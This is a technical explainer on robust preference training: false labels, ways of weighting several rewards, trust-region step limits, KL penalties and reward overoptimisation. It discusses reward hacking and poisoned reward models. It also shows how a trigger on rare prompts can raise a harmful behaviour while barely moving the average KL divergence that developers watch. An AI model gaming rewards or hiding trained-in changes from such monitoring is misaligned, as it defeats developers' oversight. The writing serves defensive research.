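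When annotators add the noise on their own devices, corruption after the noise is the more realistic case, because a dishonest annotator can skip that step and send any label. If the developer instead collects labels without noise and adds it during training, false labels can enter only before the noise. *Square χPO* shows that the error from privacy and the error from corruption then add up. But annotators have to trust the developer with their real answers.

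### When the false labels agree with one another

A loss can identify a false label only if the label conflicts with other evidence. Suppose 100 labels address how a model should describe a small political party, and a coordinated group supplied 60 of them. The dataset would be identical if those 60 were sincere and the other 40 came from a hostile group. A loss that uses only the pairs and labels produces the same policy in both cases, so the policy must be wrong in at least one of them.

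Most robust losses also strengthen the larger group. Suppose 100 labels split 60 to 40. At the start of DPO, no label looks doubtful. The 60 labels then move the policy in their direction, and the other 40 begin to look like errors. R³M at $\lambda=0.5$ raises the larger group's 60% to 67%, and downweighting by $e^{-\ell}$ raises it to near-unanimity.

A developer that records who supplied each label can detect the problem by counting the pairs that the loss corrected or downweighted for each source and subject. If R³M corrects 1% of all pairs but 15% of those from one group of annotators, more than ordinary mistakes must explain the difference. The group's members may be lying, they may have misunderstood the guidelines, or they may be the only honest people labelling that subject. The developer should find out which before letting the loss discard their answers.

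## Combining several reward signals so that none takes over

Reinforcement learning often uses several rewards at once, so a developer has to decide how much each one counts, even after dealing with false labels in one of them. The usual method is to multiply each reward by a weight and add the results. A reward's influence on the model depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight, so the weights alone don't show which rewards have the most influence.

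### Why the written weights are not the real ones

Training makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt, and less likely if it scores below. A reward that gives every response the same score therefore has no effect, however high the score is.

Suppose a helpfulness reward and a user-rating reward both have a weight of 1. They are uncorrelated, and their standard deviations are 1 and 3. The variances of uncorrelated rewards add up, so the total has a variance of $1+9=10$, and ratings supply 90% of it. The total has a correlation of 0.95 with ratings and only 0.32 with helpfulness, so ratings mostly decide which responses training favours. In general, a reward with weight $w_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ supplies the share

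$$\frac{w_k^2\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}$$

To give the two rewards equal shares, the developer would have to give helpfulness a weight of 3.

Each reward's share of the influence also changes during training. A pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half of all responses earn it, but only about 0.1 when 99% do. Adding a new reward with a wide spread can also weaken an old one's influence without changing its weight. That may be how the primary reward lost influence in the GPT-4o update, though OpenAI has not said so.

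### Adding first or normalising first

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several responses to the same prompt, gives response $i$, with total reward $r_i$, the *advantage*

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest. With several rewards, developers commonly add them up to get $r_i$. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a well-known model trained on such a sum. Dividing by the standard deviation fixes the size of the total but not its make-up, so ratings would still supply 90% of the variance in the example.

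Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, pointed out that adding first also erases distinctions. Their method, published in January 2026, has three steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the weights and add them.
3. Normalise these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that updates do not grow with the number of rewards.

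The table compares the two methods for two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, leaving out the third step.

| What the two responses pass | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reward; one reward | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Neither reward; both rewards | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| First reward only; second reward only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

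GRPO gives a response the same advantage whether it beats the other response on one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for winning on both. Liu and colleagues also write that GDPO can separate responses whose totals are all equal, but this isn't true with two equally weighted rewards. If the totals are equal, a response that scores higher on one reward scores lower on the other by the same amount, so the normalised scores cancel.

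### What GDPO improved

Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% average accuracy and 81% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76% for GRPO. They also tried GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which keeps more distinctions than ordinary GRPO, but that model never learned the format.

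In a second experiment, they gave one reward for correct answers to maths problems and another for responses of at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
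| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, beat GRPO on both measures every time, but all three models were still less accurate than before training. The length reward took over because it is easier to earn than the correctness reward. With both methods, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped.

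Lowering the easy reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly helped, changing the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

The third experiment was on programming. With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks. With three, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and fewer of its responses were too long.

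Other groups have found smaller differences. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models trained to write database queries. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 67.3% for GDPO and 65.4% for GRPO, a gap about the size of the variation between runs. With a larger model, it was 71.6% for GDPO and 70.9% for GRPO. In the paper's instruction-following tests, the gaps were 0.3 points or less.

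### Where separate normalisation fails

GDPO stretches every reward to the same spread within a group, even one that barely varies. If four responses score 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71 for tone, their normalised scores are −0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and 0.87, the same as if they had scored 0, 1, 0 and 1. If the reward model's error is about 0.01, the policy is learning from noise as strongly as it would from a real difference. A developer could add a constant of about 0.05 to each standard deviation before dividing, which would shrink these scores to about 0.09, but it would also shrink small differences that are real.

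A reward that rarely distinguishes between responses can have too little influence. If one reward separates the responses to every prompt and another does so for only one prompt in eight, equal weights give the second about 11% of the variance. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SMOPD*, found such a case in tool calling. With equal weights, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO followed the required format on 8.8% of 80 test prompts. Raising the format reward's share of the weight to 90% increased this to 97.5%, with no loss on the accuracy reward. The researchers then merged that model with one trained mainly for accuracy. The merged model still followed the format on 97.5% of prompts and did better on a separate tool-use test. But a 3-billion-parameter model had reached 97.5% with equal weights, and Liu and colleagues' 81% came from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on another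 test, so it is hard to predict when a sparse reward will have too little influence.

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, normalised accuracy and speed rewards separately after one had come to dominate training. When every answer to a prompt is wrong, the accuracy reward is constant and speed alone determines the update, so they discarded such prompts.

Separate normalisation also treats near-copies of a reward as if they were independent. Suppose a developer gives four rewards equal weights, but three are near-copies, perhaps because the same annotators labelled the data for all three. After normalisation, each reward has a standard deviation of 1. Because the three copies rise and fall together, their sum has a standard deviation of about 3 and a variance of about 9, compared with 1 for the independent reward. The copies therefore account for about 90% of the total variance,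 just as the ratings did before normalisation. Even if each pair of copies has a correlation of only 0.9, they account for 89%.

### An attempt to correct for correlation

Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026) tried to remove this double counting in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. Their method, WAS-PO, normalises each reward across the batch, then *whitens* the results, turning them into uncorrelated signals that stay as close as possible to the original rewards. It applies the weights only after whitening. In their tool-calling runs, overlap between rewards would otherwise have supplied 34% of the variance with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

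The results were mostly negative. During training, WAS-PO earned 3.8% more weighted reward than GDPO with three rewards and 3.9% more with four. On new prompts, however, its accuracy score was lower than GDPO's. With three rewards it scored 0.438 against 0.446, a difference that could be due to chance, and with four it scored about 0.03 lower. With two rewards, it did worse than GDPO during training in all seven pairs of runs. WAS-PO also differs from GDPO in normalising across the batch, and the researchers did not test the two changes separately with three or four rewards.

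Whitening can even train the model against a reward. For two rewards with weights $a\ge b$ and correlation $\rho$, the weights it actually applies to the normalised rewards are

$$\frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}}+\frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-\rho}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}}-\frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the term with $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ grows without limit, and the lighter reward's weight becomes negative once $\rho$ exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen on school maths problems. They weighted correct answers at 1 and correct formatting at 0.3, and gave the formatting reward only when the answer was also correct. The two rewards soon had a correlation of about 0.98, which made the applied weights 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for formatting. The average formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

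Whitening would not have solved the problem of the three copies either. It makes each signal's variance the square of its weight, so three equally weighted copies still supply 75% of the variance. Averaging the copies into one reward before normalising would reduce their share to 50%. Olaleye and colleagues also recommend merging near-duplicates, and suggest recording all the rewards for a few dozen steps to find them. But two correlated rewards may measure separate harms that happen to occur together, and the developer may want both to count in full.

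### Sending a reward to the words it judges

GRPO and GDPO apply a response's advantage to every word in it. A reward for playfulness therefore also strengthens whatever else a playful answer contains, which may have helped "goblin" spread. Zhai and colleagues run the finished response through the model twice, with and without a description of what one reward checks. They then give that reward more weight on the words where the description changes the model's predictions most. This raised average accuracy on database queries from 67.3% to 68.6% for the smaller model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for the larger. They tested the method on tasks with checkable answers, such as code that must run. A reward model for tone gives only a score, so a developer would have to write down what it responds to before using this method.

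### Capping a reward's value

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that strong optimisation can turn a small flaw in a reward into systematic exploitation. One defence is *reward clipping*, which replaces any score above a limit with that limit, and may do the same at the lower end. If a reward with weight $w$ can only range from 0 to $c$, it cannot overturn a lead of more than $wc$ on the other rewards. For example, a ratings reward with weight 1 and a range of 0 to 0.5 cannot make a flattering answer beat a candid one that leads by 1 point on the other rewards.

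That guarantee holds only if the developer adds the rewards without rescaling them. GDPO would rescale the capped scores back to a standard deviation of 1, so a developer who uses it has to limit the reward through its weight instead.

Clipping also removes every distinction above the limit, whereas a saturating transform reduces the differences gradually. With the function $\sigma$ from the first section, raising a score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.01. An answer that scores 1 on each of two rewards then gets 1.46 in total, and one that scores 5 and −3 gets 1.04, although both pairs of scores sum to 2. The transform therefore favours answers that do reasonably well on everything. Its drawback for safety is that $\sigma$ is nearly flat at the bottom as well, so a score of −10 lowers the total hardly more than one of −4. The logarithm of $\sigma$ flattens only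 at the top, so a terrible score still counts in full.

Constrained training limits the average score rather than the score of each response. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue conversations. One reward measured the response's similarity to a human's reply and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. As training pushed either reward up, a separate measure of quality first rose and then fell. The researchers used the turning points as thresholds, and in one version of their method solved

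$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\Big[-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\sum_i \mu_i\big(V_i(\pi)-\theta_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $V_i$ is the average of reward $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its threshold. During training, the weight $\mu_i$ rises while the average is below the threshold and falls towards zero while the average is above it. Once the weight reaches zero, training no longer directly pushes that reward up, though the reward may still rise as a side effect of increasing the others. A stricter version allows negative weights, which push the average back down to the threshold.

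To find the thresholds, a developer needs a measure of quality they trust more than the rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of other automatic text measures, not human judgments. They found that the best thresholds for the two rewards together differed from those for each alone, because the rewards were correlated. A developer who adds a reward would therefore have to search for all the thresholds again. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes repeating the search several times and keeping the most conservative threshold.

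### Shifting weight away from mastered rewards

A newer approach lowers a reward's weight as the model gets better at earning it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, keep GDPO's separate normalisation but replace each weight $w_k$ with

$$w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}$$

where $s_k$ is the current average reward on a scale from its minimum, 0, to its maximum, 1. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight falls. Suppose the model earns 95% of the formatting reward and 40% of the correctness reward, and both start with equal weights. At $\gamma=0.75$, correctness then has more than six times the weight of formatting.

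Plain GDPO needs such a correction because it magnifies rare failures. If one response in a group of 16 fails a pass-or-fail reward, the normalised gap between passing and failing is 4.0, compared with 1.9 in an evenly split group.

Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to be both correct and brief. Its average accuracy on four maths tests was 47.8% before training, 42.6% after training with GDPO, and 49.9% after training with the new method. Its answers averaged 2,212 tokens before training, 487 with GDPO, and 856 with the new method. The new method's accuracy gain over the original model is about the size of the variation between training runs, but its gain over GDPO is much larger. A rival method that weights rewards by how much they vary reached 47.4% at the same length.

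The rule carries two risks when applied to values. First, if a safety reward averages 98% of its maximum, its weight falls by about 95%, so training does little to gain the remaining 2%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the method preserves what the model has already learned. Second, the rule keeps weight on unearned rewards whether or not they are worth earning. A mistaken or poisoned reward that conflicts with all the others will stay largely unearned and keep most of its weight, much as DPO makes its largest updates on preference pairs that the policy ranks the opposite way.

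The researchers tested a milder fault by setting the length reward to zero at random. With 10% of these rewards corrupted, correctness barely changed. At 30%, correctness dropped 5.9 percentage points under GDPO and 2.1 under the new method, although each figure comes from a single run.

### Limiting how long a reward is used

A developer can also restrict a reward to part of training, as DeepSeek did with R1. Guo and colleagues report that R1's second round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400. They found that more steps with those rewards "may lead to reward hacking", where the policy learns to score well without giving better answers. For mathematics and code, they used fixed rules to assign rewards because reward models had proved easy to exploit in long training.

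Four hundred steps can still change a model a great deal. Over the whole second round, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. A reward used last may also have more influence, since no later training can undo its effects. Guo and colleagues' reason concerns the number of steps, so it would apply equally to 400 steps at the beginning.

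Instead of fixing the number of steps in advance, a developer can collect fresh human ratings during training and stop when the ratings fall. Moskovitz and colleagues note that this is harder with several rewards, because each stops being a good guide at a different point. If the developer ends the whole run when the first reward becomes unreliable, the model loses what it could still learn from the others. The developer could instead switch off only the unreliable reward, but would then need a separate test for each one.

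### Adding a reward or giving it a veto

When rewards are added, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for qualities such as brevity and warmth, but a developer may not want any amount of helpfulness to make up for instructions that could get someone killed. A veto rules out the trade. In its simplest form, a response earns the other rewards only if it passes a required check:

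$$r=\begin{cases} r_{\text{check}}+r_{\text{other}} & \text{if } r_{\text{check}}\ge t\\ r_{\text{check}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Making one reward conditional on another can work where changing its weight fails. In the maths experiment, Liu and colleagues also tried giving the length reward only to correct answers, so that the model could no longer be rewarded for short wrong ones. With GDPO, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%.

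The same arrangement makes rewards correlated, because all the rewards that depend on the check drop to zero together when the model fails it. This was the main source of correlation in Olaleye and colleagues' experiments. If three rewards depend on one check, passing it counts four times, once for the check itself and once for each reward. If the model almost never passes, it learns almost nothing from those rewards.

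A softer alternative is to maximise one main reward while requiring a minimum average on each of the others, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026). However, a model can meet a required average and still fail in individual cases. For example, it can meet a 95% safety requirement while giving a dangerous answer one time in twenty.

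When a check is unreliable, adding its score to the other rewards is safer than giving it a veto. Suppose a safety classifier wrongly rejects one in ten good answers about medicine doses. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the classifier has a weight of 0.5, each mistake lowers the answer's total by at most 0.5, and a much more useful answer can make up the difference on the other rewards. A veto would wipe out the answer's whole score, and the model may learn to give vague replies that never trigger the classifier. A manipulated veto is also worse than a manipulated reward with a small weight, because it can reject all the better answers, even though it can't raise a bad answer's score on the other rewards.

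Using several reward models to score the same quality makes a single model's errors less damaging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) found that combining their scores conservatively, for example by taking the lowest, always reduced over-optimisation in one standard form of reinforcement learning. This works less well if all the models learned from the same labels, because they may make the same mistakes.

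User ratings are a poor basis for a veto because they can favour flattery and outsiders can manipulate them. They work better as a capped reward with a small weight. Before giving any check a veto, a developer can test it on 300 randomly chosen answers that experts consider acceptable. If it rejects none, the developer can be 95% confident that it wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of such answers.

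## Limiting how far the model moves in training

A developer can also restrict how far training moves the policy, whatever rewards it combines. A *step limit* keeps the policy close to its previous version at each update. A *total limit* keeps it close to a fixed reference model. Only a total limit restrains gradual drift over many updates, but some training software applies just a step limit by default, and some in effect applies neither.

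### Two limits with different anchors

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), set a step limit. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the current batch of responses, and let $u=\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the factor by which training has changed a token's probability since then. TRPO solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[u\,A]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\delta$$

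where $A$ is the advantage, as in the previous section. The policies that satisfy the constraint make up the trust region.

This constraint is expensive to compute for large models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (PPO), replaced it with a clipped probability ratio:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(u\,A,\;\mathrm{clip}(u,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)\big]$$

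If the advantage is positive, the objective rises until the token is 1.2 times as probable as before, then stays flat. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops improving once the token's probability falls to 0.8 times its old value. GRPO uses the same clipped ratio.

The total limit is the KL penalty from the first section:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

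The two limits are easy to confuse because either can use a KL divergence. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, but it measured distance from the previous policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, clipping the ratio scored 0.82, the best KL penalty 0.74, and training without a limit −0.39. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) describes PPO's KL penalty as keeping the policy close to a reference model, which is a different limit. A developer who reads that a method "uses a KL penalty" therefore has to check which policy the penalty measures distance from.

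### How small steps add up

PPO resets $\pi_{\text{old}}$ after every round. If a token's probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of twenty rounds, it ends up $1.2^{20}\approx38$ times as high as at the start, so a token can go from 1% to 38% without any round exceeding the limit.

A limit on the KL divergence of each step has the same weakness, and it lets a source that always pushes the same way move the model further than one whose pushes vary. For small moves, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. Twenty equal steps in one direction therefore produce 400 times the KL of a single step, while twenty in random directions produce about 20 times as much. If each step has a KL of 0.001, the totals are 0.4 and about 0.02.

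### Why clipping does not bound even one step

Once a token's ratio passes 1.2, the clip stops that token from raising the ratio further, but nothing brings it back down. Updates for other tokens can still raise it, because all tokens share the same parameters. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, can also raise it. Every ratio is 1 at the start of a round, so the clip has no effect on the first update, and a large first update can go past the limit.

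*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) measured how far ratios go past the limit on standard reinforcement learning tasks, not language models. With a limit of 1.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task. The overall update pointed in the direction that pushes an out-of-range ratio further out in 25% to 45% of sampled cases, depending on the task.

The clip also covers only the tokens the model wrote. Suppose the old policy would continue a sentence with "yes" 50% of the time, "no" 30% and "perhaps" 20%, and the batch contains only "yes" at that point. Training could leave "yes" at 50% while "perhaps" falls almost to zero and "no" rises to almost 50%, without triggering the clip. Wang and colleagues proved that the KL divergence has no upper limit in such cases, even if the ratio for the sampled token stays within range.

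### When neither limit is active

The clip matters only if the software updates the policy more than once on the same batch of responses. *It's Not You, It's Clipping* (Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman, 2026) points out that some GRPO software makes a single pass over each batch by default. The policy being trained is then still the one that wrote the responses, so the ratio is always 1. Some popular implementations also set $\beta$ to zero, which saves the memory needed for a reference model. With both defaults, only the size and number of the updates limit how far the model moves.

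The same training recipe can behave differently in different software. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) compares two common training frameworks. One splits a batch into smaller groups and updates the policy after each, so the clip can take effect even in a single pass, while the other does not split the batch. Developers can check how their own setup behaves by logging how often the clip takes effect and how far the policy is from the reference model.

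### Newer step limits

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) argues for limiting the absolute change in a token's probability, as its method DPPO does, instead of the ratio of new to old probability that PPO uses. PPO clips a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% because the ratio is 100, though the model's behaviour has hardly changed. It allows a fall from 99% to 80%, a ratio of 0.81, even though 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other tokens.

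Qi and colleagues trained a model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve. Without a trust region, training eventually collapsed. They traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of the updates, in which training on a poorly scored response had cut a token's probability by more than 50 percentage points. Blocking only those updates kept training stable. This suggests that strong negative feedback on something the model usually does needs the tightest limit.

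DPPO may, however, be worse than PPO at controlling unwanted habits. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.15 as DPPO's recommended threshold. A word with a probability of 0.1% could then reach 15.1% in one round before the limit applied, whereas PPO's clip would take effect at 0.12%. A rare habit like the goblin mentions could therefore spread faster under DPPO. Qi and colleagues also trained two models on scores from a learned reward model, and DPPO raised those scores faster and further than GRPO, which is an advantage only if the reward model is right.

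Other groups changed how the limit takes effect:

- Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, compute the nearest set of token probabilities within a fixed KL divergence of the previous policy, and train on those. This raised success rates by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in maths and 7 to 18 in programming. The model's actual output can still leave the trust region, so they add a penalty that pulls it back.
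- Yao and colleagues replaced DPPO's cut-off with a penalty that grows smoothly and reverses the update beyond the limit. It matched or beat the best rival in six maths settings. Training with no trust region got worse over time in three of the six, in one case falling from 25% accuracy to 17%.
- Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, limit an estimate of the KL divergence, $u-1-\log u$. This amounts to clipping the ratio with more room above 1 than below it. A lower limit of 0.8, for example, goes with an upper limit of about 1.23.
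- Dwyer and colleagues replace $u$ with $(1-\alpha)u+\alpha$ and remove the clip. They describe the result as a soft trust region, but its gradient is simply $1-\alpha$ times the unclipped gradient. In their runs, which had no KL penalty, this was equivalent to taking slightly smaller steps with no limit at all.

Most of these experiments measured stability and scores on tasks with checkable answers. Çağatan and colleagues came closest to testing bad feedback, because their reward model could be exploited by writing longer answers. They replaced the clipped ratio with

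$$u\,A-\frac{|A|}{0.4}\,(u-1)^2$$

which peaks at $u=1.2$ when the advantage is positive and falls beyond that, so training pulls the ratio back. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first two rows, a judge model compares its answers with a fixed set of others.

| Measure (%) | Before training | Clipped ratio | Clipped ratio, no KL penalty | Quadratic penalty | Quadratic penalty, no KL penalty |
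|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 16.4 | 17.1 | 16.1 |
| Win rate corrected for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Following exact instructions | 59.6 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| Average of six ability tests | 60.3 | 53.1 | 50.5 | 57.7 | 57.2 |

With the clipped ratio, answers grew longer as the reward rose, and most of the gain in win rate disappeared after correcting for length. The quadratic penalty kept length stable and preserved more of the model's abilities. The KL penalty, at the software's default strength, made much less difference than the form of the step limit. But the researchers matched the runs on training settings rather than distance from the reference model, so some of the quadratic penalty's benefit may come from the model having moved less.

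### What the KL penalty allows

As the first section explained, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose there are two kinds of response, and the reward for the first kind is higher by a gap $g$. If the reference model gives the first kind with probability $q$ and the best policy gives it with probability $p$, the rescaling cancels out of the odds:

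$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\;e^{\,g/\beta}$$

With a reward gap of 2 and $\beta=0.5$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^4\approx55$, so a response that starts with a probability of 1% rises to about 36%. If the developer caps the gap at 1, for instance by clipping the reward, the factor is $e^2\approx7.4$ and the response rises to only about 7%.

The penalty discourages movement but does not cap it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a developer who rescales the rewards without adjusting $\beta$ changes how strongly the penalty restrains the model.

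A developer can get a firmer limit by stopping training, or raising $\beta$, once the measured KL divergence reaches a set value. If the total divergence is 0.1, a behaviour that appears in 1% of the reference model's responses can rise to at most about 8%. This limit holds whatever the rewards are, but it applies only to the behaviour's average rate across all prompts.

### Large changes on rare prompts

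Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, and training raises the rate of a harmful behaviour on those prompts from 0.1% to 90%. The KL divergence on those prompts is about 5.9, which is very large. But it adds only 0.0006 to the average over all prompts, so a developer who watches the average would see almost no change.

The theory behind TRPO avoids this problem by limiting the KL divergence in every situation. Schulman and colleagues found this impractical because it requires a separate constraint for each situation, so they limited the average divergence instead. This worked about as well in their experiments, but those involved simulated robots and Atari games, and no attacker was trying to hide a change.

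A KL penalty protects rare prompts better than a cap on average KL divergence does, because the penalty applies to each prompt separately. At $\beta=0.5$, raising the probability of a harmful behaviour from 0.1% to 90% when a trigger is present is worthwhile only if the reward for that behaviour is about 4.6 higher than for the alternative, however rare the trigger is. A poisoned reward model could produce such a gap unless the developer caps the reward.

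The developer can also calculate the KL divergence for each training prompt and read the prompts with the highest values. Among a million prompts, the trigger above would appear in about 100, and those prompts should rank near the top. Long responses also raise the divergence, so it helps to compare responses of similar length. Some prompts will rank high because the model learned something useful there, so a person has to read them. This works only for triggers that appear in the prompts the developer checks.

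### Reward overoptimisation

The reference model also protects against honest errors in a reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when training pursues an imperfect reward too far. They let one "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment, used its labels to train a second reward model, and optimised a policy against the second. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, it followed

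$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data.

With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 20. The policy has 85% of the maximum gain at a KL of 5, but less than half of it at 100. If the real curve is similar, stopping well before the peak gives up much less of the gain than going far past it. But a developer can't tell where the peak is without a gold model, and has none. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues also found no clear law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

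Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, although a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well. Models trained under a tight KL limit also relied more on simple features such as length. A strict limit may therefore reduce the total change while a larger share of that change goes into the habits that are easiest to learn.

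*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty works if the reward's errors are *light-tailed*, which roughly means that huge errors are extremely rare. Loosening the penalty can then bring large gains in actual usefulness. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, some policies earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than the reference model.

For example, suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one nonsensical answer a score of 10,000, and the reference model writes that answer once in a billion responses. A policy that writes it once in a thousand raises its average reward by 10. The KL divergence is only 0.013 because the policy is otherwise unchanged. Clipping the reward would remove most of that gain. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed errors, but warned that future rewards might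 not be.

In Lian's training runs on a number puzzle, performance did not steadily improve or worsen as $\beta$ increased. A developer therefore has to choose $\beta$ by trying several values and comparing the results on a measure that is not part of the reward.

### Which source uses up the allowance

All these methods act on the combined result of training, which is their main weakness for limiting a single source. Suppose a ratings reward favours a flattering response by 2 points, and an annotators' reward favours asking a clarifying question by 1 point. At $\beta=0.5$, flattery rises from 1% to 36%, and clarifying questions rise from 10% to 45%. Doubling $\beta$ limits flattery to 7% but also limits clarifying questions to 23%. Keeping $\beta$ at 0.5 and capping the ratings reward at a gap of 1 point also limits flattery to 7%, but leaves clarifying questions at 45%.

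A fixed total makes the sources compete. For small moves, the KL divergence of the best policy is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta^2}$$

where the variance is that of the total reward over the reference model's responses. Each uncorrelated reward therefore uses up a share of the KL equal to its share of the variance. In the previous section's example, with standard deviations of 1 for helpfulness and 3 for user ratings, ratings would account for 90% of the movement.

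Suppose the developer holds the total KL at 0.05. With helpfulness alone, this requires $\beta\approx3.2$. After adding the ratings, it requires $\beta=10$, which cuts the effect of helpfulness on the log-odds of any response by about two-thirds. The total KL is the same as before, so it doesn't show that the ratings, because their scores vary widely, have displaced much of the influence of a signal the developer may trust more.

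### Separate allowances for each reward

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave each reward its own KL penalty when training models to answer questions about images. The model first describes an image and answers the question, then answers again using only its description. One reward depends on whether the first answer is correct, and the other on whether the description was enough to produce a correct second answer. Each pass has its own advantage and penalty coefficient.

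Li and colleagues did this to keep the two learning signals distinct, not to contain bad feedback. In their formula, each penalty measures distance from the policy that wrote the text, so it limits how far the model moves in each step but not how far it drifts in total. The design also requires each reward to have its own text. If two rewards judge the same responses, there is only one KL divergence, and penalties with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the same as one penalty with coefficient $\beta_1+\beta_2$.

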